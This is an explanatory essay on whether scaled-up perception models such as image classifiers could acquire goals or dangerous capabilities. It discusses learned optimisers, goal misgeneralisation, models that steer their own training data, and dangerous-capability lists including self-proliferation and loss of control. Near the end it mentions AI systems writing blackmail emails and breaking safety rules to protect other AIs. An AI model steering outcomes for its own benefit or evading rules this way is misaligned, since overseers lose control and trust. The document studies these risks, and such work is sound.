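# Could Narrow Perception Models Become Goal-Directed or Dangerous?

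## What perception models are, and what goals and dangerous capabilities mean

A perception model is a computer program that recognises, describes or predicts what cameras, microphones and other sensors record. Phones use perception models to find faces in photographs, hospitals use them to mark suspicious patches on scans, and carmakers use them to detect pedestrians. A perception model takes no actions, and its training does not reward it for anything that happens after it answers. Most concern about advanced artificial intelligence is about systems that work towards objectives over many steps and can write, run software or hold a conversation. To consider whether any of that concern applies to perception models, suppose engineers took an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" and "bicycle", and made it a million times larger. Would it ever develop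 goals or become able to persuade people?

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes how these networks work. Information passes through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, or weight. In a network that processes images, the first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The features emerge from a very large number of these adjustments, rather than being written by hand.

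### From classifiers to agents

A face detector and a chess program can have much the same architecture. They differ in their inputs, their outputs and what training favours, and one can order current systems by these differences.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What training favours | Perception only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled classifier | An image | A probability for each category on a fixed list | Agreement with labels that people attached | Yes |
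| Self-supervised encoder | An image or video | A list of numbers that other programs can use | Correct prediction of a hidden part of the data | Yes |
| Image-text model | An image, often with a question | A caption, an answer, or a score for how well words fit the picture | Agreement with the text that accompanied the image | Yes, while it only matches or describes |
| Video generator | A text prompt, a first frame or both | Video | Resemblance to recorded video | Borderline |
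| World model with a planner | Observations, and a goal or reward to plan for | An action | Accurate prediction; the planner then searches for actions that score well | No (the world model alone is borderline) |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | An observation | An action | Total reward over time | No |
| Language-model agent | An instruction and the results of earlier steps | Text, including commands to software | Prediction of text, then approval from raters or success at tasks | No |

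In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data itself, so no person has to label anything. The training program hides part of an image, the network fills in the gap, and the program compares the result with what it hid. Engineers then keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into numbers. These numbers summarise the image well enough that a much smaller program can use them to sort, search or measure.

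Image-text models learn from pictures paired with existing text. After the main prediction stage, developers train many commercial versions further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This post-training moves the models away from pure perception by adding objectives other than fidelity to the picture.

Video generators are trained mainly to predict sensory data, with no actions and no reward for outcomes, though they aren't strictly perception models because they produce footage from prompts. Unlike a category label, a clip of several seconds can show a sequence of steps that leads to a result, so video generators are the closest case to a perception model in which researchers can test for planning.

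A world model predicts how a scene will change, often given a proposed action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), which is the probability of the next state *s*, the next observation *o* and the reward *r*, given the present state and an action *a*. Without the action and the reward, this is close to a video predictor, and researchers disagree over whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora count as world models.

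A world model does not choose actions on its own. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a system called PlaNet to illustrate what a planner adds. PlaNet has components that estimate the current state, predict the next state from an action, and predict reward. At each step, the planner generates many candidate sequences of actions, runs each through the predictor to get an imagined future (a rollout), adds up the predicted rewards, and shifts its candidates towards the sequences with high totals. If the reward component were replaced, the planner could use the same predictor to pursue a different goal.

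A system's policy is the part that chooses actions from observations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, write it as π(a | x), the probability of each action *a* given an input *x*. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that led to more reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this as a search through possible policies for one that maximises the expected sum of future rewards.

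An agent is a system that observes, acts, and observes the results of its actions in a loop. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that usage of the term varies considerably. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The survey also includes two tasks that help show where perception stops. In visual question answering, a system receives a fixed view and a question about it. In embodied question answering, the system might be asked which room the blue couch is in and have to move through the house to find it. The answer could be the same word in both tasks, but the system's outputs change what it observes next only in the embodied task.

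Language-model agents close this loop with text. A surrounding program, called scaffolding, puts a goal and the latest results into the model's input, executes the model's output as a command, and repeats. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a model that only predicts human text has no goals, but people can use it in a goal-directed way with scaffolding, because its output then resembles what a person with the stated goals would have written. A model's position on the ladder therefore depends on its scaffolding as well as its training.

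### What making a model larger means

Scaling means increasing the number of weights, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training, usually all together. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million weights, and a million times that is 25 trillion. Scaling in this strict sense does not change the objective or the interface. The enlarged classifier would still take in a picture and return a probability for each category on its list, and training would still push those probabilities towards the labels. The effect of the extra capacity inside the network is open to dispute.

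Newly announced models often combine scaling with other changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes earlier progress largely to bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training. It attributes progress since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and extra computation during use. Post-training can change the objective, so an ability that appears after post-training is poor evidence of the effect of size alone.

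### What it means to have a goal

People talk as if almost anything can have a goal, saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees or that a chess program wants to win. A behavioural definition lets us leave open what, if anything, such a system experiences. Goal-directedness is how far a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, even when circumstances change. This definition separates skill from goals, and Everitt and colleagues base their formal measure on that separation. A weak chess program that uses all its ability to try to win is more goal-directed than a strong one that uses only part of its ability.

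Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask in *Agents and Devices* whether a system is described more economically by a rule that maps inputs to outputs or by an objective that it optimises. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as the objective "keep the temperature near the setting". For a strong game-playing program, the objective is far shorter. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a vast list of weights, while "it wants to win" is brief and fits its play.

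The face detector is a hard case for this test, because its weights also make a long list and "it aims to mark faces correctly" is also short. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a sharper test, which is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The paper's first example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. If someone rebuilt a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But an engineer who knew about the change would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. The paper treats reinforcement learning the same way. A policy with frozen weights generally fails, but the training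 process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

A chess program that searches ahead does well by this standard, because it would choose different moves if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game. A face detector would mark the same places in an image even if its marks were connected to an electronic lock that opened whenever it marked a face. Retraining it on the same labelled photographs would not move the marks either, whatever the lock did, because the labels fix the target. The door's opening could affect the training only if a person changed the labels to take it into account.

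MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prove that, under their measure, a system cannot be goal-directed towards an outcome that its decisions cannot affect. A detector whose marks have no influence on who walks past therefore cannot be directed towards more people walking past. But its marks do affect whether it is correct, so one could still say it has the goal of being accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a classifier trained with log likelihood, a standard score based on how much probability the model gave to the true category, has no preference between states of the world. By the same account, a classifier whose training counts one category double does have a preference. This seems to be a preference only in a very limited sense, since a cancer-screening model trained with a heavy penalty for missed tumours is more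 likely to report tumours but does nothing to cause them.

People who ask whether a model could "want" something usually mean more than this. Ngo and colleagues define the stronger sense as planning towards internally represented goals, meaning that the system consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This is a claim about what happens inside the network, which is harder to check than behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, by behaviour or by mechanism. This objection is strongest for cases like the thermostat, where two descriptions fit equally well, and weaker for the chess program and the face detector, which respond so differently to a change in consequences that it hardly matters which words we use to describe them.

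### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, whether the system uses it on its own account or a person directs it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up an influential list, with harms in mind on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It includes:

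- persuasion and manipulation, which means shaping people's beliefs or getting them to do what they otherwise would not;
- long-horizon planning, with many interdependent steps and sensible changes of plan when obstacles appear;
- cyber-offence, from finding flaws in software to exploiting them undetected;
- weapons acquisition, including usable instructions for making a biological weapon;
- self-proliferation, the item nearest to what others call autonomy, in which a system breaks out of its computing environment, earns money and pays for more computing power.

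The remaining items on the list are deception, political strategy, building other AI systems, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested).

Later lists overlap heavily with this one. *PropensityBench* (2025) covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess four systemic risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that one of these is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Developers set their own thresholds for such abilities.

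None of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues list is a visual skill. They also deliberately exclude harm caused by a model performing an important task badly. If a pedestrian detector misses a child, the child can die, but that failure would not appear on any of these lists.

### Goals, abilities and outputs

Arguments about whether a perception model could become dangerous often run together questions that can have different answers:

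- Does the model have goals of its own?
- Does it hold abilities that someone else could direct?
- Can its outputs express those abilities at all?

Safety evaluators already separate goals from abilities to some degree. Shevlane and colleagues test what a model can do separately from its propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats propensity as how often and why systems use their capabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds affordances, its term for the range of actions open to a system. It claims that loss of control requires goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances together, so removing any one of them would prevent most such risks.

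The claim does not extend to misuse, where a person supplies the goal. The same paper proposes a powerful predictor without goals and concedes that a user could ask it to help design a bioweapon or tailor propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing it. The model does not need every ability that a harmful project requires, because people or other AI systems can sometimes provide the missing ones, as Shevlane and colleagues point out.

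A model's outputs get less attention than its goals or abilities, perhaps because a language model's outputs can express nearly anything. A classifier can only choose from a list of categories that someone else wrote. If the list has a thousand categories and a person reads only the top one, each picture yields about ten bits of information. Making the network a million times larger would not add categories, so whatever it had come to represent about human psychology, it could not persuade anyone to do anything. An encoder outputs a list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader, but another program can turn it into sentences or motor commands. An engineer could do the same with the giant classifier by connecting a text generator to its inner layers, without retraining the classifier.

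## What training rewards: prediction compared with reinforcement learning

The main theoretical reason to expect a perception model not to have goals is that training doesn't reward it for the effects of its answers. A face detector trained on stored photographs can lower its loss only by marking the faces in them more accurately. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can also increase its reward by changing what happens next. The formulas for updating the weights show both this difference and its exceptions.

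### The gradient with fixed data

Let θ stand for the weights of a network and *z* for one training example, such as a photograph with its label. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the network is on that example. Supervised learning, which means training on examples with known answers, lowers the average loss over a fixed set of *n* examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

The gradient, written ∇, lists how much a quantity rises or falls with a small change in each weight. The examples do not depend on the weights, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

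∇L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

At each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Each example contributes only the adjustment that would improve the model's answer to that example. The adjustment doesn't account for what the answer would have caused, such as a door opening or a car stopping. Self-supervised learning uses the same formula, with the hidden part of the image in place of the label.

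A larger network has more weights but the same formula. It may find better ways to reduce the loss, but it cannot do so by changing the photographs.

### When a model influences its own data

Now suppose that the model's outputs affect the world and that the world supplies the next data. Write p(z; θ) for the probability of meeting example *z* while a model with weights θ is in use. The expected loss becomes

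L(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz

The weights appear twice, once in the loss and once in the probability of the data, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇L(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ) dz

Because ∇p equals p ∇log p, both terms are averages over the data that the model meets:

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) derives the gradient in this form. E[∇ℓ] is the ordinary supervised gradient, which we can call the accuracy term. The other average, the loss times the gradient of the log-probability of the data, is a steering term. That gradient, ∇log p(z; θ), is the direction in which to move the weights to make example *z* more likely. Training moves against the overall gradient, so including the steering term would make high-loss examples rarer and low-loss examples more common. This would reward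 a model for changing the world so that its future inputs became easier.

With a fixed dataset, p does not depend on θ, so the steering term is zero. When a deployed model influences its data, the term is no longer zero, but ordinary training still leaves it out. Engineers collect the new data, treat them as given, and compute only the accuracy term. Including the steering term takes deliberate work, so nobody is likely to add it to an image classifier by accident. Izzo and colleagues had to assume a mathematical form for the data distribution and then estimate, from a series of past deployments, how that distribution changed with the weights. They needed another algorithm, presented in their follow-up *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), for cases where people take time to respond to a new model.

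Reinforcement learning uses the counterpart of the steering term and nothing else. Let τ be a whole sequence of observations and actions, and R(τ) the total reward for it. The reward comes from the environment and does not contain the weights, so there is no accuracy term, and the gradient of the expected reward is

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ)]

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the world's responses. The response probabilities do not contain θ either, so ∇log p(τ; θ) reduces to a sum of ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ) over the steps. This makes reinforcement learning practical, because the training program can calculate the gradient without a model of how the world works. It credits every action with the reward for the whole sequence, including an early action that leads to reward twenty steps later by making the situation easier. REINFORCE is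 the simplest algorithm of this kind, and Izzo and colleagues suggest a "REINFORCE-style" estimate as one way to calculate the steering term for a predictor.

### A classifier that controls the lights

Suppose a camera watches a corridor, and a classifier estimates the probability that someone is there. If the estimate reaches 28 per cent, the building turns the lights on before the next image. The corridor is dark and empty, and the best estimate the classifier can make in the dark is 26 per cent. That gives the correct answer, "empty", a probability of 74 per cent, so the log loss is 0.30. The lights stay off, and the loss on the next image is 0.30 again.

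A slightly different network gives "person" a probability of 29.5 per cent. This answer is worse, with a loss of 0.35, but it turns the lights on. The next image is therefore bright, and the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 90 per cent, with a loss of only 0.10.

| Network | First image | Second image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Steering answer | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

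Training image by image pushes the model toward the accurate answer, which has the lower loss on the dark image (0.30 rather than 0.35). When a bright image comes next, training improves the answer to that image and gives no credit to the earlier answer that turned on the lights.

But suppose the engineers train many copies with small random differences, let each copy run its own corridor for a day, and keep the one with the lowest total loss. They keep the network that steers, because its loss is 0.45 and the loss of the one that doesn't is 0.60. They never wrote a reward for turning on lights, and they would say they were selecting for accuracy. If they had scored the copies on the same stored footage instead, turning on lights would not have helped the steering copy, and its loss on the first image would have been 0.05 higher. Whether selection favors steering therefore depends on whether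 a model's score includes the effects of its own earlier answers.

The winning network need not contain a plan or any representation of lights. It could be a classifier that, in the dark, overestimates the probability that people are present by a few percentage points. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. By that test, the adaptation happens in the selection process. If turning on the lights had made the images harder to classify, the engineers would have kept a different copy, but the copy they actually kept would still overestimate that probability.

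### Selection between whole models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this kind of selection experimentally. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a change is present if the change would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Which training methods keep an incentive hidden is an empirical question.

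In their supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if its prediction for one goes above 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first quantity, so it lowers the total error whenever the other quantity's variance is larger than 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it distorts one prediction to make the other quantity predictable.

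Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the loss function and the gradient training of each copy were unchanged.

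In their second test, a policy repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Defecting raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers used REINFORCE but counted only the immediate reward, so the policy should have learned to defect. It did, but when they added population-based training, it often cooperated.

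Cooperation appeared even when selection followed every single step, so the fact that selection judges the copies over a longer period than the gradient does cannot fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperators because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is now collecting the benefit and looks better than its rivals. To test whether this correlation could produce cooperation without selection between copies, they ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, again counting only immediate reward. It settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. Setting a learner's horizon to a single step therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

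The researchers also simulated a news service, in which a small network predicted which of ten types of article each user would click. Showing people an article always raised their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less, so the recommender changed its audience whatever the training method. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent, and caused less change below that level. This suggests that ability matters once selection has exposed an incentive, and that scaling could make this exception worse even though it cannot create the incentive.

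Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners between copies of the environment. In the corridor example, a network that turned on the lights would be moved to another corridor for the next image, and another network would get the easy image. Rotation reduced failures in the two small tests to near the ordinary level, although one configuration still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work in the news simulation, where the environments grew different and the best predictions for one audience no longer suited another.

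All of these systems are tiny, and the experimenters gave each one an opportunity to steer. Population-based training also copies weights directly, which gives it more influence over the result than a typical search over training settings. The experiments show that selection can expose an incentive that gradient training ignores, but they don't show how often this happens when companies develop perception models.

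### Retraining and stable predictions

A model's predictions can also affect the data it is later retrained on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). For example, a bank that estimates a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the results.

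They distinguish two kinds of model that one might look for in this situation. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when people use a model with weights θ. An optimal model has the lowest expected loss on the data it brings about, compared with every other model on the data that *it* would bring about:

θ_optimal = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model is the best available for the data that it has itself produced, with those data held fixed:

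θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model on the outcomes its predictions have influenced returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time when the published forecast is 50 per cent, and 0.3 of a percentage point more for every point the forecast rises above 50. If the first forecast is 60 per cent, the coin lands heads 63 per cent of the time. Retraining moves the forecast to 63, then 63.9, and eventually to the stable forecast of about 64.3 per cent, at which the coin lands heads as often as predicted.

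With these numbers, their formula puts the optimal forecast at 75 per cent. The coin then lands heads only 67.5 per cent of the time, so the forecast is off by 7.5 percentage points. Its average squared error is still lower than that of an accurate forecast, 0.225 against about 0.230, because exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Like the network that turns on the lights, the optimal forecaster gives up some accuracy to make the outcome more predictable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that an optimal model need not be the best model even for the data that results from its own use. In this example, if the coin's chance of heads were fixed at 67.5 per cent, forecasting 67.5 per cent would give a lower error than forecasting 75.

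*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that the result of training depends on whether the gradient is taken inside or outside the expectation. Ordinary retraining takes it inside, which treats the data as given, keeps only the accuracy term, and leads to stable predictions. Taking it outside also counts the prediction's effect on the data and leads to optimal predictions.

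Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. A neural network's loss is not generally bowl-shaped in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data respond to the network's predictions instead of its weights, and uses repeated retraining to look for a stable classifier.

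*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) provides good evidence that retraining does not steer toward data that is easier to predict. In some problems, retraining converges to the only stable model even though that model has the highest expected loss of any model when its effect on the data is included. A process that reduced loss by changing the world would move away from that model.

Even so, retraining can change the world considerably. The coin went from 60 to 64.3 per cent heads, although nothing in the training favoured a more lopsided coin. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that a behaviour can still occur incidentally after the incentive for it is removed. A retrained perception model could harm the people it observes without having anything that resembles a goal.

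### Perception systems in feedback loops

Perdomo and colleagues discuss applications such as fraud detection, predictive policing, recommendation and computer opponents in online games. These systems learn mainly from transactions, crime records, clicks and game results, so they are only indirect evidence about models that process images or sound.

Among perception systems, driver assistance is probably the clearest candidate for such a loop. If a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector on footage from customers' cars, the detector has influenced that footage, because its output affects when a car brakes and therefore what the camera records next. Medical imaging could form a loop through the labels. If radiologists see a program's marks before they write their reports, and the developer takes new labels from those reports, one version's mistakes can become training targets for the next.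 Speech recognition has the same problem when a developer trains on automatic transcripts that people have corrected but that still contain errors they missed.

In each of these loops, the engineers would normally score the new model only on how accurately it predicts the data that came back. The old model influenced that data, but training does not reward either model for that influence. The loop may entrench errors, which can be serious in a hospital, without favouring models that steer the data.

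Choosing which version to release could favour steering. Suppose the carmaker installs two versions of the detector in different cars and keeps the one that makes fewer errors on the road. A version that reports too many hazards might make its cars drive more slowly, which would give it sharper images and more time to identify each object. That version could win the comparison for the same reason the steering network won in the corridor. Testing both versions on the same stored recordings would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't show how each version performs in use.

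Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this distinction into a design rule. They propose a powerful system that estimates the probability of statements about the world, and require its training to be "consequence-invariant". Informally, this means training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The rule explicitly forbids choosing between saved versions of the model by their error after deployment. Developers may add observed consequences to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary facts to be predicted. A conventional image classifier follows the informal rule if its developers train it on stored photographs and select it on other stored photographs, but the carmaker's comparison on the road would break the rule.

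Under this rule, the predictor can still estimate what would happen if it announced a particular forecast, just as it would estimate the effect of any other event. When several forecasts would each be correct if announced, a separate program chooses between them using criteria that people can inspect. This kind of training therefore allows a model to predict the consequences of its own forecasts, as long as no training signal favours one consequence over another.

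### What a missing incentive leaves open

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues address this with a bound:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

They define *R* by grouping randomly initialised predictors by loss and taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the factor by which training can increase that share. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors over many queries, which random networks would rarely produce. They expect *C* to be small because training without information about consequences could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations.

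The bound follows from its assumptions, but the claim that *C* and *R* are small rests on plausibility arguments, since the proposal does not yet include a working system in which to measure them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a model's outputs. The argument for a small *R* seems particularly strong for an ordinary classifier such as a face detector, which has far fewer ways to coordinate its errors towards a distant result than a predictor that answers any question in natural language.

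A bound on harmful behaviour also does not establish how a network works internally. Training compares answers with targets, so two networks that give identical answers on every training image have the same prediction loss, however they arrive at those answers. One might recognise shapes directly, while the other might contain a learned optimiser, which searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a related failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards.

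Goal-seeking structure could also come from the data. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that a model trained to imitate what people write will also imitate human drives, even though it isn't rewarded for the consequences of its output. A labelled photograph contains much less evidence of human drives than a conversation does, and a video of someone searching for their keys is somewhere in between. If a perception model acquired goal-seeking structure, its training would not reward it for achieving anything in the world. But the prediction loss would not remove the structure either, as long as the model's answers on the training images stayed accurate.

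## Arguments that enough capability brings goals with it

Training might produce goal-seeking without rewarding it, because searching for a good outcome is often an effective way to do a hard task. For example, a person who has learned how to look for exits can get through an unfamiliar maze, which memorising the route through another maze would not allow. Several well-known arguments start from observations like this and conclude that capable enough systems will have goals. Most of these arguments concern agents and language models, and their premises apply much less well to a model that only perceives.

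### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, in their account, training optimises image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers generally don't optimise anything themselves.

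Training is an optimiser too, since it searches through possible weights. It might therefore find a network that is a second optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training favours networks that perform well with limited capacity.
2. On some tasks, a network that searches for its answer performs better than one that relies on stored rules.
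3. Training can reach such a network through a series of small improvements.
4. On those tasks, therefore, training may produce a learned optimiser even if nobody intended it.

The objective of a learned optimiser may also differ from the one its developers used in training. Suppose they reward a system for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. The system would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might navigate skilfully to a red chair instead of a door.

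Whether search helps depends on the task, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a deliberately simple model of this. A task has N different situations, each of which needs its own strategy. Training has a fixed amount of optimisation power P, measured in bits, and each bit halves the set of candidate strategies. It can spend this power on tuning rules for every situation, or it can spend f(x) of it on building a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs. The total power applied to each situation is

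(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training must divide its tuning among all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it faces. As an invented example, let P be 1,000 bits and f(x) be x². With two situations, tuning alone provides 500 bits for each, and the best amount of search raises this only to 500.5. With 40 situations, tuning alone provides 25 bits for each, and adding 20 bits of search raises the total to 35.

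Search suits chess and Go because players constantly meet positions that nobody has seen before. Search can also replace a long list of answers with a short procedure. For a single enormous maze, a general path-finding algorithm may take less space than a list of every turn, so training that favors short programs might produce the algorithm even from that one maze. Larger networks can represent more algorithms, and networks with memory can search for longer.

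Other pressures make learned optimisers less likely. A penalty on running time favours quick rules over search. If part of a search algorithm is useless on its own, training by small improvements may never produce a whole one. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that developers of many 2019 models used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours doing the optimisation in advance.

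A photograph classifier doesn't need a separate strategy for each image, even though the images vary widely, because a feature that helps it recognise ears in one picture will help in the next. N is therefore effectively small. A typical classifier also processes each image in one pass of fixed length and keeps nothing for the next image. Making it a million times larger would give it room for a search algorithm, and extra layers would give it more steps to run it, but training would produce such an algorithm only if search reduced the classifier's errors.

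An image classifier might use internal search for some images. Given a dim photograph of a cluttered room, it could compare several arrangements of objects and settle on the one that best explains the shadows. It would then be a learned optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it would be searching through interpretations of a picture. They worry most about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures extend to the real world. They leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

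### Long tasks and persistence

Nate Soares takes a more direct route from ability to goals in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), a post whose point he describes as almost tautological. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A long task, such as a large and novel engineering project, requires bringing about a particular outcome in a complicated world.
2. Unexpected obstacles will come up, so a system that succeeds must keep finding ways around them and returning to its course.
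3. A system that brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles "wants" that outcome, in a purely behavioural sense.
4. Systems that can do long tasks will therefore tend to want things.

Premise 3 is a definition that closely matches the behavioural definition of goal-directedness. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but this would start to seem reasonable if the blender fetched more apples from the pantry and plugged itself back in, whatever was going on inside it.

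The argument looks stronger when the task is scientific research. Nobody can list the steps for curing cancer in advance, so people have to specify the task by its outcome. A system that did years of such work would also have to learn new facts and skills. Some researchers conclude that any AI capable of research on the scale of the Manhattan Project will behave approximately as if it chose actions for their results. They also expect it to have the wrong goals, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training.

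Premise 2 seems to fit building a rocket better than designing one. One of Soares's examples of a long task is writing a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. An author could do this by deciding on the ending first and adding hints to the earlier volumes, and no outside events would keep pushing the story off course. The ability and the wanting can also belong to different parts of a system. When someone keeps asking a language model what to do next and acts on its answers, the person and the model together keep returning to the outcome, while the model only answers questions. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that we should worry about the combined system.

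A similar disagreement concerns how far a system's goals extend. A chess program reliably gets around its opponent's defences, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from switching off the computer. In principle, developers could train a research system to optimise its papers the way a chess program optimises its moves, by scoring the papers on their scientific quality and ignoring what happens after people read them. The main question is whether anyone could keep the optimisation within that limit when the research is as open-ended as curing a disease.

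For a classifier, the argument fails at premise 1. It has no long task, and it does nothing about obstacles. If someone covers the lens with a hand, the classifier processes the blocked image as it would any other.

### Representing an agent and being one

Perception models often have to deal with people, and to predict what someone will do, a model may need to work out what that person is trying to achieve and how they are likely to go about it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about other people's optimisation could probably reuse the same machinery to optimise for itself. It might even be impossible to predict human behaviour without running something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one option over another, in which case a good enough predictor of people would contain an optimiser.

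But a model can represent an agent without being one, just as a chess commentator can predict that White will offer a draw without wanting one. Suppose a video model receives footage of a woman who checks her coat pockets, then her bag, then the kitchen counter. To predict that she will look under the newspaper next, the model probably needs to represent her search for a missing object. It stops predicting a search if she finds her keys, and it represents a different goal if the footage changes to a man making tea. A goal of the model's own would persist across videos and influence its predictions even when that made them less accurate.

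*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* relies on this distinction to argue that a system can learn to explain and predict agents, including ones that deceive people or tamper with their own rewards, without becoming an agent itself.

The distinction between predicting an action and taking it is hardest to maintain for language models, because both can produce the same text. A language model that predicts a blackmailer's email has written a blackmail email, whereas a video model that predicts someone opening a door does not open a real one. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain some of the misbehaviour of current AI systems, especially misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task. Its example is peer preservation, in which a system breaks safety rules to protect other AIs.

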